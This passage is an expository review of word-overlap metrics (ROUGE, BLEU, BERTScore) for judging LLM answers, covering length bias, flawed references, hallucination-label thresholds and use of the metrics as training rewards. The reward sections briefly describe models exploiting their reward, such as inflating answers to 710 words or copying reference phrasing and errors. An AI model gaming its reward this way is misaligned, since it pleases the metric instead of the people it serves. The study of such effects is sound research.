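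But the LLMs could not always know how short their summaries should be. One of the four datasets pairs ministry publications averaging about 23,000 tokens with website summaries averaging 91 tokens. The prompt asked for a "factual and concise summary" but gave no length. A 300-word summary would follow that instruction reasonably well, yet it would be more than three times as long as a typical reference. The two scores disagreed widely only among the six LLMs whose summaries averaged more than three times the reference length.

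These figures are for summarization. Longer answers also tended to score lower on *MÖVE*'s question-answering tasks, but the wordiest models there were weak, including one whose answers were 52 times as long as the references. The results therefore can't show whether a good long answer would lose points.

### Short references and Arabic word forms

The length effect is most severe when the reference is only a word or two. Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues (2025), in *BALSAM*, tested 22 LLMs on a wide range of Arabic tasks. They first used BLEU for translation and ROUGE-Lsum for everything else. A small model, SILMA-9B, came first, which surprised them enough to read samples of the outputs and then have three people rate the LLMs' answers from 0 to 3. SILMA-9B came 18th. The averages for four of the models, without translation, were:

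| LLM | ROUGE-Lsum | People (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| SILMA-9B | 0.33 | 1.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 2.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.19 | 2.46 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | 2.44 |

SILMA-9B's answers were terse. When the reference answer was "Paris", it replied with that one word, while other LLMs wrote 25 words or more. A 25-word answer containing "Paris" has a ROUGE-1 of 2/26 = 0.08, although it may be just as correct.

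Unsmoothed BLEU-4 is zero unless the answer shares four consecutive words with the reference, so the answer "Paris" scores 0 even when the reference is also "Paris". Al-Matham and colleagues found many zero scores for this reason, even when single words and word pairs matched.

ROUGE and BLEU also miss matches in Arabic because the definite article is attached to the noun, so they treat "kitab" (book) and "alkitab" (the book) as different words. In English, the answer "the book" gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.67 against the reference "book", but the Arabic equivalent gets 0.

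#### Extracting the answer first

One remedy is to remove the extra words before scoring. Al-Matham and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract a concise answer from each output, then compared the metrics with people's ratings again. The table shows the correlations for five of the 13 task categories and the average for all 13.

| Task | ROUGE-Lsum, full output | ROUGE-Lsum, extracted | BERTScore, full output | BERTScore, extracted |
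|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Text classification | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Sequence tagging (labeling parts of a text) | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Summarization | −0.39 | −0.75 | 0.09 | −0.60 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

BLEU's average rose less, from 0.13 to 0.19. Each category had only about 20 questions, so the values for single tasks are rough, but the pattern makes sense. Extraction helps most when a long output contains a short answer, as in many factual questions. A summary or an explanation of how vaccines work contains no short answer, so extraction probably removes content that the reference also contains.

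Extraction also removes the main advantage of these metrics, that they are cheap to run and don't depend on an LLM's judgment. When Gemini graded the extracted answers itself, its scores had an average correlation of 0.92 with people's scores. Al-Matham and colleagues dropped ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore and now rank the LLMs using only an LLM judge.

### Poor references

So far the reference has been correct and complete. These invented examples show what happens when it isn't:

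| Problem with the reference | Reference | Good answer | ROUGE-1 of the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | nine planets orbit the sun | eight planets orbit the sun | 0.80 |
| Partial | leaves change color because chlorophyll breaks down | leaves change color because chlorophyll breaks down and reveals yellow pigments while some trees also make red ones | 0.56 |
| Badly written | cuz the chlorofil goes away lol | because the chlorophyll breaks down | 0.18 |

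ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore all give their highest score, 1.00, to an exact copy of the reference, faults included, so an answer that is better than the reference can only lose points for being different. This mattered less when machine-written texts were clearly worse than human ones, because making them more like the reference usually improved them.

#### GPT-3 and scraped news summaries

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, showed how large the resulting error could be. They compared GPT-3, which was told only to summarize the article in a given number of sentences, with two models trained on existing summaries. BRIO was trained on one dataset at a time and had the best published scores. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarization.

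The references in these datasets were not written as examples of good summaries. The CNN references were bullet points published alongside the articles. Each BBC reference was the article's first sentence, which was removed from the text to be summarized.

For each of 200 recent articles, three people chose the best of the models' summaries, with ties allowed. The table shows how often the majority preferred each model's summary, along with the model's ROUGE-L score on 500 older articles from each dataset.

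| Model | Chosen as best, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Chosen as best, BBC | ROUGE-L, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |

People preferred GPT-3 on both the CNN and BBC articles, but it scored lowest on ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore. Its ROUGE-L score was 7 points below BRIO's on CNN and 20 points below on BBC. Before this study, researchers distrusted small differences in ROUGE but considered gaps of 5 points or more a good sign of what people would prefer.

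BRIO and T0 had an advantage because they had learned to imitate the references. A fourth dataset, Newsroom, supports this explanation. It was the only one of the four that T0 had not been trained on, and the only one on which GPT-3 had the higher ROUGE-L (22.2 against 21.4). People clearly preferred GPT-3 overall, but all three agreed on it for fewer than 30% of the articles. Goyal and colleagues conclude that readers have no single definition of a good summary, which is another reason not to treat one summary as the standard.

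#### Are LLM answers now better than the references?

Newer LLMs sometimes write better answers than the references, depending on the task and on who wrote the references. In translation, machine translations are often better. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined expert ratings from the Conference on Machine Translation, which cover both machine translations and the human reference. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Experts found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair and year.

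Errors in a reference translation can lower the score of a correct translation. The 2024 English–German test has two human translations of every segment. Kim and colleagues took 288 segments in which one translation had no errors and scored that translation against the other with chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. The error-free translations averaged 59.9 when the other translation also had no errors, and 52.2 when it had errors. Part of this drop may come from the segments themselves, because the second group also scored lower on a metric that doesn't use a reference.

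Carefully written references can still be better than LLM output. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rank human reference summaries against summaries from five LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. The human summaries won 66% to 90% of the comparisons. They got higher ratings for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude got higher ratings for coherence.

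In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer human advantage on open-ended business questions. Experts wrote answers to 33 questions, and other experts ranked them blind against the answers of six LLMs, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The human answer came first in 74% of the rankings. The test somewhat favored people, because the experts who wrote the answers had also written the questions and the grading checklists, and had revised the questions until an LLM missed at least 40% of the checklist. Arnal and colleagues also report that automatic measures are inadequate for open-ended questions like these.

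### How far more references help

Even good references share little wording when different people write them. *References Matter* (2025) scored human summaries against other people's summaries of the same text. On three datasets, the average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 out of 100. On one of them, the ROUGE-1 scores of human summaries of the same article differed by about 35 points on average, while those of summaries by 20 systems differed by less than 20. The choice of reference can therefore affect a score more than the choice of system.

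To test whether the choice of references changes rankings, the researchers repeatedly drew references at random and ranked the systems each time. With one reference per text, BLEU and ROUGE often produced quite different rankings between draws. On news summaries, when ROUGE used the best match among several references, it needed 5 to 10 of them to give rankings as stable as BERTScore's with one. ROUGE's rankings were more stable when it averaged scores over the references instead of using the best match.

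A stable ranking can still be wrong, so the researchers also compared the scores with people's ratings. For summaries by older systems, each additional reference improved the correlation. For summaries by four LLMs of texts in various genres, more references left the correlation unchanged or slightly lower. People had rated these LLMs' summaries very highly, often above the human references, so the metrics had few differences in quality to detect.

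Other results on adding references are also mixed. In *BEAMetrics* (2021), which covers several kinds of text generation, ROUGE-1's average correlation with human ratings was 0.29 whether it used one reference or all the available ones. In *REAM♯* (2021), adding up to ten good replies as references improved BERTScore's correlation with human ratings on open-ended conversation, but not BLEU's.

#### References written by LLMs

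Human references are expensive, so *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite each one in ten ways, for example by changing the sentence structure, using synonyms or making it less formal. The candidate's score is its best against any version. In the paper's example, the reference is "The apple is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved" and the candidate is "My favorite fruit is apple, while hers beloved is banana". Three rewritten references raise the candidate's BLEU from 0.014 to 0.251 and its BERTScore from 0.923 to 0.958.

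The rewritten references also improved agreement with people on translations from the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation:

| Metric | Pairs of systems in the right order, one reference | With ten rewrites | Kendall's τ for Chinese–English sentences, one reference | With ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5% | 77.7% | 0.145 | 0.194 |
| BERTScore | 77.4% | 82.1% | 0.316 | 0.342 |

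The gains leveled off as the number of references grew, and Tang and colleagues suggest that using more than 20 may not be worthwhile. For single Chinese–English sentences, keeping the highest score worked better than averaging the scores over all references, because a good translation only needs to resemble one reference. They also warn that rewriting can damage technical terms in fields such as finance and medicine.

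Paraphrasing a reference changes its wording and is supposed to keep its meaning. It would have helped the true medicine answer, but not the ELI5 answer that explained the jellyfish's nerve net, because no paraphrase of the reference would mention a nerve net. Paraphrasing also keeps a reference's errors, so ten paraphrases of "nine planets orbit the sun" would all be wrong.

#### When good answers contain different facts

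A simple model shows how many references such questions might need. Suppose there are six valid points and a good answer makes any three of them, which gives 20 possible combinations. If writers choose their points at random, the chance that a reference makes the same three points as a given answer is 1/20, or 5%. With five independent references, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 20, it is 64%. With 20 paraphrases of a single reference, it is still 5%, because they all make the same three points.

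BLEU should have an advantage here because it pools the references and can match each point to a different reference. In this model, five references together contain all three of the answer's points 91% of the time. But BLEU still counts only matching wording, which may be why extra references didn't help it on conversations in *REAM♯*.

An LLM could supply references with more varied content by answering the question several times instead of rewriting a human answer. But answers would then score higher for resembling that LLM's answers, even where those are wrong. *References Matter* found that LLM summaries vary less than human ones, and warned that using LLM summaries as references could introduce biases that are hard to detect.

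## What goes wrong when the scores label data or train models?

Some researchers also use ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore to label answers as correct or wrong, then test another method against those labels. Others use the scores as a reward, a number that a model learns to raise during training. Errors in the scores can then distort conclusions about the tested method or change how the trained model behaves.

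### Labels from a threshold

To test a program that detects hallucinations (fluent but false outputs), researchers need thousands of answers labeled as correct or wrong, and labeling them by hand is slow. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) instead labeled an answer correct if its ROUGE-L against the reference was above 0.3. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists other papers that set the threshold at 0.5 or tried values from 0.1 to 1.0.

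If the reference is a single word, the rule amounts to a limit on length. An answer that includes the word passes a threshold of 0.3 only if it has five words or fewer. With a threshold of 0.5, the limit is two words. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues give these examples of answers that ROUGE misjudges:

| Question | Reference | Answer | ROUGE-L | Label at 0.3 |
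|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | 0.15 | wrong |
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | wrong |
| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | correct |

The rule would also fail on long answers. On ELI5, even the human answers most similar to another human answer averaged a ROUGE-L of only 0.26, so a threshold of 0.3 would probably label most human answers as hallucinations.

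The rule worked reasonably well where it was first checked. *Semantic Uncertainty* reports a manual check of 200 answers from each of two datasets, which found that the labels were right for 96% of the answers to trivia questions and 89% of the answers to questions about a passage. On the trivia questions, the model's apparent accuracy fell from 51% to 46% when the threshold was raised to 0.5, and to 39% when an exact match was required, but the score of the detector being tested moved by less than 0.01. The model was OPT, an older model without chat training, and the prompt for the trivia questions included ten examples of very short answers. Chat models often reply in full sentences, even to a question with a one-word answer.

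### Detectors that looked better than they were

Janiak and colleagues tested the 0.3 rule on chat models. They used about 11,600 questions from three datasets: NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (longer questions). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered them, with instructions to be as brief as possible. The researchers labeled every answer twice, once with the rule and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The judge counted refusals as hallucinations.

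They then ran six detectors, none of which uses the reference answer. The table shows each detector's AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the BERTScore tests, for Mistral on NQ-Open with no example answers in the prompt. Here, AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random hallucination a higher suspicion score than a random correct answer.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
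|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | How widely the model's internal vectors spread | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | How much the internal vectors differ between ten answers to the same question | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found the tokens it wrote | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic Entropy | How much the meanings of ten answers differ | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| LN-Entropy | How improbable ten answers are on average, adjusted for length | 0.718 | 0.645 |
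| LogDet | Spread of the internal vectors, calculated another way | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Length only | Number of tokens in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

The choice of labels changes which detector looks best. With ROUGE labels, the top detector is eRank, which Janiak and colleagues had themselves adapted for this task, but with the judge's labels it is Semantic Entropy.

The abstract reports drops of "up to 45.9%", which refers to Perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the difference divided by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives a drop of about 31%. Another table in the paper does divide by the original score, so the paper reports eRank's average drop with Mistral and example answers as both 19.0% and 15.9%. Comparing the margins above 0.5, the score for guessing, may be more useful. Perplexity's margin fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about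 three quarters.

With the judge's labels, the AUROC rose in 8 of the 36 comparisons that had no example answers in the prompt. For Llama on TriviaQA, Semantic Entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 and Perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. The largest drops were with Mistral, which often gave long answers despite the instruction to be brief. ROUGE labeled only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge accepted 39.0%. With five example answers in the prompt, the figures were closer, at 20.9% and 35.8%.

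### Length as a hidden cause

Random labeling errors would make a detector look worse, not better. Suppose a share *a* of the answers labeled correct are really wrong, a share *b* of those labeled wrong are really correct, and these errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. Then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

ROUGE labeled 92.2% of Mistral's answers as incorrect. If the judge's labels are the truth, ROUGE labeled at least 31.2% of all the answers as incorrect when they were correct, so *b* is at least 31.2/92.2, or 0.34. If ROUGE's errors were random, Perplexity's true AUROC of 0.584 would then be at most 0.556 when measured with ROUGE's labels. It was 0.852, so the errors must be related to something that also affects Perplexity. Santilli and colleagues prove more generally that random label errors add noise without favoring any detector, but a bias shared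 by a detector and the labels distorts the ranking.

ROUGE and many hallucination detectors are both biased against long answers. ROUGE tends to label them as wrong, and the detectors give them higher hallucination scores. One common detector multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and treats a low result as a warning. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens gets 0.59 and one of 25 tokens gets 0.07, only because it is longer. When ROUGE supplies the labels, this detector appears to find hallucinations when it has only found long answers.

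In Janiak and colleagues' tests with Mistral, EigenScore correlated with answer length at 0.89 and eRank at 0.80. Length alone beat all six detectors under ROUGE labels. Perplexity, however, tended to be lower for Mistral's longer answers (−0.42), so its AUROC should have been below 0.5. No AUROC in the paper is that low, so the researchers may have used whichever direction worked better for each detector.

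Santilli and colleagues found the same problem with eight detectors, four models and four question-answering datasets. Counting tokens or characters did well when ROUGE or BERTScore supplied the labels, but came last when LLM judges did. They also had four people label each of 450 answers. The LLM judges agreed best with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer in order. That rule doesn't penalize length, but a model could satisfy it by listing several possible answers.

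Length does provide some information about errors. In Janiak and colleagues' study, answers that the judge labeled wrong tended to be longer than those it labeled correct. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten answers from Mistral had an AUROC of 0.713 across the three datasets, close to the 0.732 of Semantic Entropy, the best detector. ROUGE labels exaggerate this moderate signal, making length look like an almost perfect detector.

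#### Repeating an answer

To isolate the effect of length, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no facts. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" has a ROUGE-L of 2/4 = 0.50. "It is Paris. It is Paris." has 2/7 = 0.29, so one repetition changes its label from correct to wrong. The AUROC rose with each further repetition:

| Dataset | Original answers | 1 repetition | 2 repetitions | 4 repetitions |
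|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

A detector thus seemed to get better at finding false answers, although none of the facts had changed. The paper doesn't name the detector. Its starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match Perplexity's, but its starting value for SQuAD is 0.842, while Perplexity's is 0.516 elsewhere in the paper. The effect is in the direction the ROUGE formula predicts, but its size is less certain.

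#### How far to trust the judge

The case against ROUGE labels depends on the judge being more accurate. Janiak and colleagues had three people check 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. People agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels, compared with 74% of the judge's. Each method caught 96% of the hallucinations that people found. In discussing this check, Janiak and colleagues describe ROUGE as having high precision but missing many hallucinations, whereas their table and abstract show high recall and low precision.

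The researchers deliberately chose many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these percentages are not general error rates. When two methods give opposite labels, one must be wrong, so a sample like this makes at least one method look bad. The sample does show that people usually sided with the judge. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, a GPT-4 judge matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples not selected for disagreement.

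Part of the problem is the fixed threshold. Janiak and colleagues measured how well each metric separated answers the judge accepted from those it rejected. ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. BERTScore had 0.77 and 0.73, and BLEU did worse still, so replacing ROUGE with BERTScore would not have helped. All three datasets have short reference answers, so these results are only indirect evidence about paragraph-length answers.

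Some newer work has abandoned the rule. *CHORD* (2026), which proposes a new detector, uses an LLM judge for its labels, citing ROUGE-L's errors. But a judge can introduce its own bias. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same LLM supplies the labels and is part of the detector, its mistakes could make the detector look better than it is.

### Early attempts to train on ROUGE

Using a score as a reward affects a model more directly than using it to label data, because training makes the model write more of whatever scores well. Researchers used ROUGE and BLEU as rewards long before chat models. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) found that ROUGE scores hardly indicated which summaries people liked. Models trained with a reward learned from human ratings of 2,500 summaries wrote summaries that people rated higher than those from models trained with ROUGE.

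In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested how far selecting summaries by a score can go before it stops improving them. A model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of the same Reddit post, and the researchers kept the one that scored highest, using either ROUGE or one of several reward models, which are trained to predict which of two texts people will prefer. People then compared the chosen summaries with the reference summaries. Choosing by ROUGE improved quality less than choosing by a reward model, and quality began to fall sooner.

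Choosing the answer with the highest score improves quality less when the metric is weak. If quality and score both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the expected gain in quality is r times the highest score's distance above the average, with both measured in standard deviations. That distance is typically 1.42 for the highest of 8 random scores and about 3.4 for the highest of 2,048. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with people on about 57% of pairs of summaries from their ordinary models, which corresponds to an r of about 0.22. Choosing from 2,048 summaries should then raise quality by about 0.75 standard deviations, whereas a perfect metric would raise it by about 3.4.

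Quality eventually fell, although in this calculation choosing from more summaries never lowers it. ROUGE must therefore have stopped predicting quality among the highest-scoring summaries, which were probably unusual texts that matched the reference for reasons unrelated to quality. The reward models also stopped predicting quality under stronger optimization, so the problem is not specific to word overlap.

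ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. On summaries from a model trained with human feedback, it matched people's judgments only 50% of the time, the same as guessing, while people agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU can work well as a reward for open-ended answers if the references are good, although the results above suggest that it should work poorly.

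They first tested BLEU on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The prompts had no reference answers, so other LLMs wrote them. The table shows how often each method preferred the same answer as the user:

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both) |
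| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |

BLEU did worse than length alone when the reference came from a very weak model. Gemini's references did worse than Claude's, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. ROUGE-L and BERTScore performed about as well as BLEU.

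This is much better than the 51% to 58% agreement that ROUGE and BERTScore mostly achieved on Reddit questions. One likely reason is that many instructions ask for a particular format as well as particular facts. For example, one user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The reference had a heading for each language and the figure 6.1 billion. BLEU gave 0.18 to the answer that shared these features and 0.10 to the other. Another possible reason is that LLMs wrote both the answers and the references, whereas a Reddit reference can differ from a good LLM answer in style as well as content.

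#### Training

Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely and the others less likely. The weight given to each answer is:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

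If four answers have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.22, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Scores of 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62 would give the same advantages. BLEU therefore only has to put the answers to one prompt in roughly the right order. It doesn't matter that good answers often have low absolute scores, or that some references are harder to match than others.

Chang and colleagues started from 50,000 prompts, mostly about writing, and selected the 5,000 on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. People had written about 45% of the references in the larger set, and LLMs had written the rest. For comparison, the researchers also trained models with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, with random rewards, and by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the references directly. GPT-4.1-mini then judged the models' answers on four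 benchmarks. The average scores were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it on Llama. BLEU was also up to 48 times faster to compute. The comparison with random rewards rules out the possibility that any reward would have worked. The Llama model had already been trained on all 50,000 references before this stage, because the original model was too weak to start from.

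The researchers looked for signs that the model had learned to exploit BLEU and found few. On tests of creative writing, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU and 67.2 when trained with the reward model. An automatic fact-checker rated the BLEU version's answers more factual than the reward-model version's on two datasets and about equal on a third, although this checker doesn't test whether an answer addresses the question. More than half of the smaller Qwen model's answers began with "Certainly!", but under 1% of the references did, so BLEU can't have rewarded the habit directly.

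The human evidence is weaker than the benchmark results. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. Counting ties, one judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The second person preferred the reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5%, so if they called more than 5% of the pairs ties, they preferred the reward model overall.

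### When training exploits the metric's errors

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results with ROUGE-L and BERTScore. They also used GRPO, but their references came from ELI5 and two other datasets. They compared the two metrics with a general reward model called GRM and with PrefBERT, a small model they had trained on human and LLM ratings to score an answer against a reference. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. GPT-4 and four of the paper's authors rated answers from 1 to 5.

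| Training | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRM reward | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the models trained with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward lower than the starting model. People rated them slightly higher, but on only 150 prompts, so the safest conclusion is that these rewards did little to improve the model. The ROUGE-L model repeated two-word phrases almost twice as often as the starting model. For a smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-4's average rating fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore. People did not rate the smaller models.

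The difference from *BLEUBERI* probably comes more from the references and starting models than from the metric, since Chang and colleagues also got good results with BERTScore as the reward. They began with models that had little or no training in following instructions, so the references were usually better than the models' own answers. Li and colleagues began with finished chat models and trained them to imitate Reddit replies, some of which were casual or wrong. On the ELI5 questions, supervised fine-tuning lowered GPT-4's rating of the 3-billion-parameter model from 3.90 to 2.19. A reward for resembling those replies pulls the model in the same direction.

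A good reference also limits some kinds of exploitation. The model trained on GRM, which doesn't use a reference, learned to write 710 words per answer. GPT-4 rated these answers highly, but people did not. The models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore stayed near 180 words, because text that matches nothing in the reference lowers the score. BLEU's brevity penalty and clipping also discourage very short answers and repeated phrases.

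But these limits don't ensure that an answer is true. A model can still gain by copying the reference's usual phrases while getting a number wrong, especially if most of its answers to a prompt contain the same mistake and differ only in wording. In mathematics, a correct answer can also score poorly, because two correct solutions can share few words. In a larger sample of Chatbot Arena prompts, Chang and colleagues found that BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning.

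The amount of training matters too. *BLEUBERI* used 5,000 prompts at four per update, or 1,250 updates, and did not test how much longer training could continue before quality fell. BLEU's 74% agreement with users came from comparing answers by different models, whereas during training it has to rank several answers by the same model, which are usually more alike.

Training can also teach a model to repeat mistakes in the references. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 news articles for which people had strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary. Ten of the references contained information that was not in the article, probably because they were highlights from the news site rather than true summaries. A model rewarded for matching such references would learn to add facts it could not get from the article.

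## When are these metrics worth using, and what should go with them?

ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore are worth using when the goal is to measure similarity to another text, or when a test on the same kind of question has shown that similarity correlates with quality. Outside translation, few uses have passed such a test. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. The correlations were mostly 0.70 or higher only when BLEU was used to evaluate whole translation systems. Reiter concluded that BLEU can help developers of translation systems discard bad ideas quickly. The evidence did not support using it on single texts, on other kinds of generated text, or as the main proof that a system works.

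### Suitable and unsuitable jobs

| Job | Suitable? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Catching regressions between versions of one system | Yes | A person reads the answers that changed most |
| Scoring answers with fixed wording or many names | Often | A check for the required words |
| Finding near-copies | Yes | Another method for paraphrases |
| Choosing which answers to read first | Yes, with care | A random sample of the other answers |
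| Judging whether an answer is true | No | A check against a source |
| Choosing between strong models on open questions | No | Blind comparisons by people |
| Certifying safety-critical answers | No | Expert review of every kind of failure that matters |

These metrics can help a team catch regressions, which are unintended losses of quality after a change to a system. The metrics' biases mostly cancel out when the team compares the old and new versions, because the two usually write alike. The team can also use the old version's answers as the references. A low score then means that an answer has changed a lot, for better or worse, and someone should read it.

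The spread of the scores is more informative here than the average. If an update leaves 5% of answers empty, an average ROUGE-L of 24.0 falls only to 22.8, but the share of answers scoring zero rises from almost nothing to 5%. Neither the spread nor the average will show a lost "not" or a changed number, so the team also needs some questions whose answers a program can check exactly.

In earlier sections, the metrics did best on answers with fixed wording, such as names, local facts and German exam solutions. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* adds that BLEU may be a rough first check on computer code and database queries, though it doesn't measure whether they work. For example, "select name from users where age > 18" and the same query with "<" share seven of eight tokens, which gives a ROUGE-1 score of 0.88. The two queries return different people, so running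 the query is a better test.

When the right answer is a name or a date, the simplest method is to check whether the response contains it. On trivia questions, Wang and colleagues found that this check matched human judgments on 90% to 92% of answers, depending on the system. It wrongly rejects variants such as "Leo Messi" for "Lionel Messi" unless someone lists them as correct answers.

**Near-copies.** Long runs of shared words rarely arise by chance, so a high BLEU-4 between two long texts is good evidence that one copies the other or that both copy a third text. BLEU-4 can therefore help find duplicate answers, or test questions that also appear in the training data. But word matching can miss paraphrases. ELI5 had been filtered for overlapping questions by comparing weighted word counts, yet Krishna and colleagues still found the paraphrases described earlier for 81% of a sample. Even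 a classifier trained to recognize paraphrases found one for only 46% of the same questions.

**Screening.** A team with 10,000 answers and time to read 200 can start with the lowest scores. It shouldn't reject low-scoring answers automatically, because the true medicine answer would score near the bottom and the false one near the top. Reading a random sample of high-scoring answers gives an estimate of how many errors the screening misses.

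Current strong models often differ by less than the metrics can detect. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) surveyed recent papers on news summaries and found that new systems beat earlier ones by 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on average. When two systems were less than 0.5 points apart, their ROUGE ranking had almost no relation to how people ranked them. Open questions allow more varied answers than news summaries do, so the smallest meaningful difference in score is probably at least as large for them.

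Certifying a system for medical or legal advice requires showing that serious errors are rare. If experts check *n* randomly chosen answers and find no serious errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one answer in 1,000 has a serious error therefore takes about 3,000 checked answers, none of them with a serious error. A high average similarity score doesn't reduce that number, because an answer with a serious error can score as high as one without.

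### How to validate a metric on a new task

1. Pick about 100 questions at random from real use, and collect an answer to each from every system. Older versions of a system count as extra systems.
2. Have two people who know the subject grade every answer separately, without seeing which system wrote it or what the metric gave it.
3. Compute answer-level agreement. For each question, correlate the metric with the average grade across the systems, then average these correlations over the questions.
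4. Compute system-level agreement from each system's average score and average grade.
5. Put an interval around each result.
6. Compare the metric with length alone, and score three extra texts for each question: the question itself, a random answer to another question, and a second human answer.

The graders' knowledge of the topic matters. Krishna and colleagues used volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, who took about two minutes per pair of answers and found it hard to judge whether answers on unfamiliar topics were correct.

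Suppose a company tests ROUGE-L on six systems, once with 100 questions that ask for explanations and once with 100 that ask for product names, dates and part numbers. Each test has 600 answers. At two minutes per answer, two graders need 40 hours in total for each test. These are invented results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Check | Explanations | Product details |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-level correlation between the two graders | 0.62 | 0.80 |
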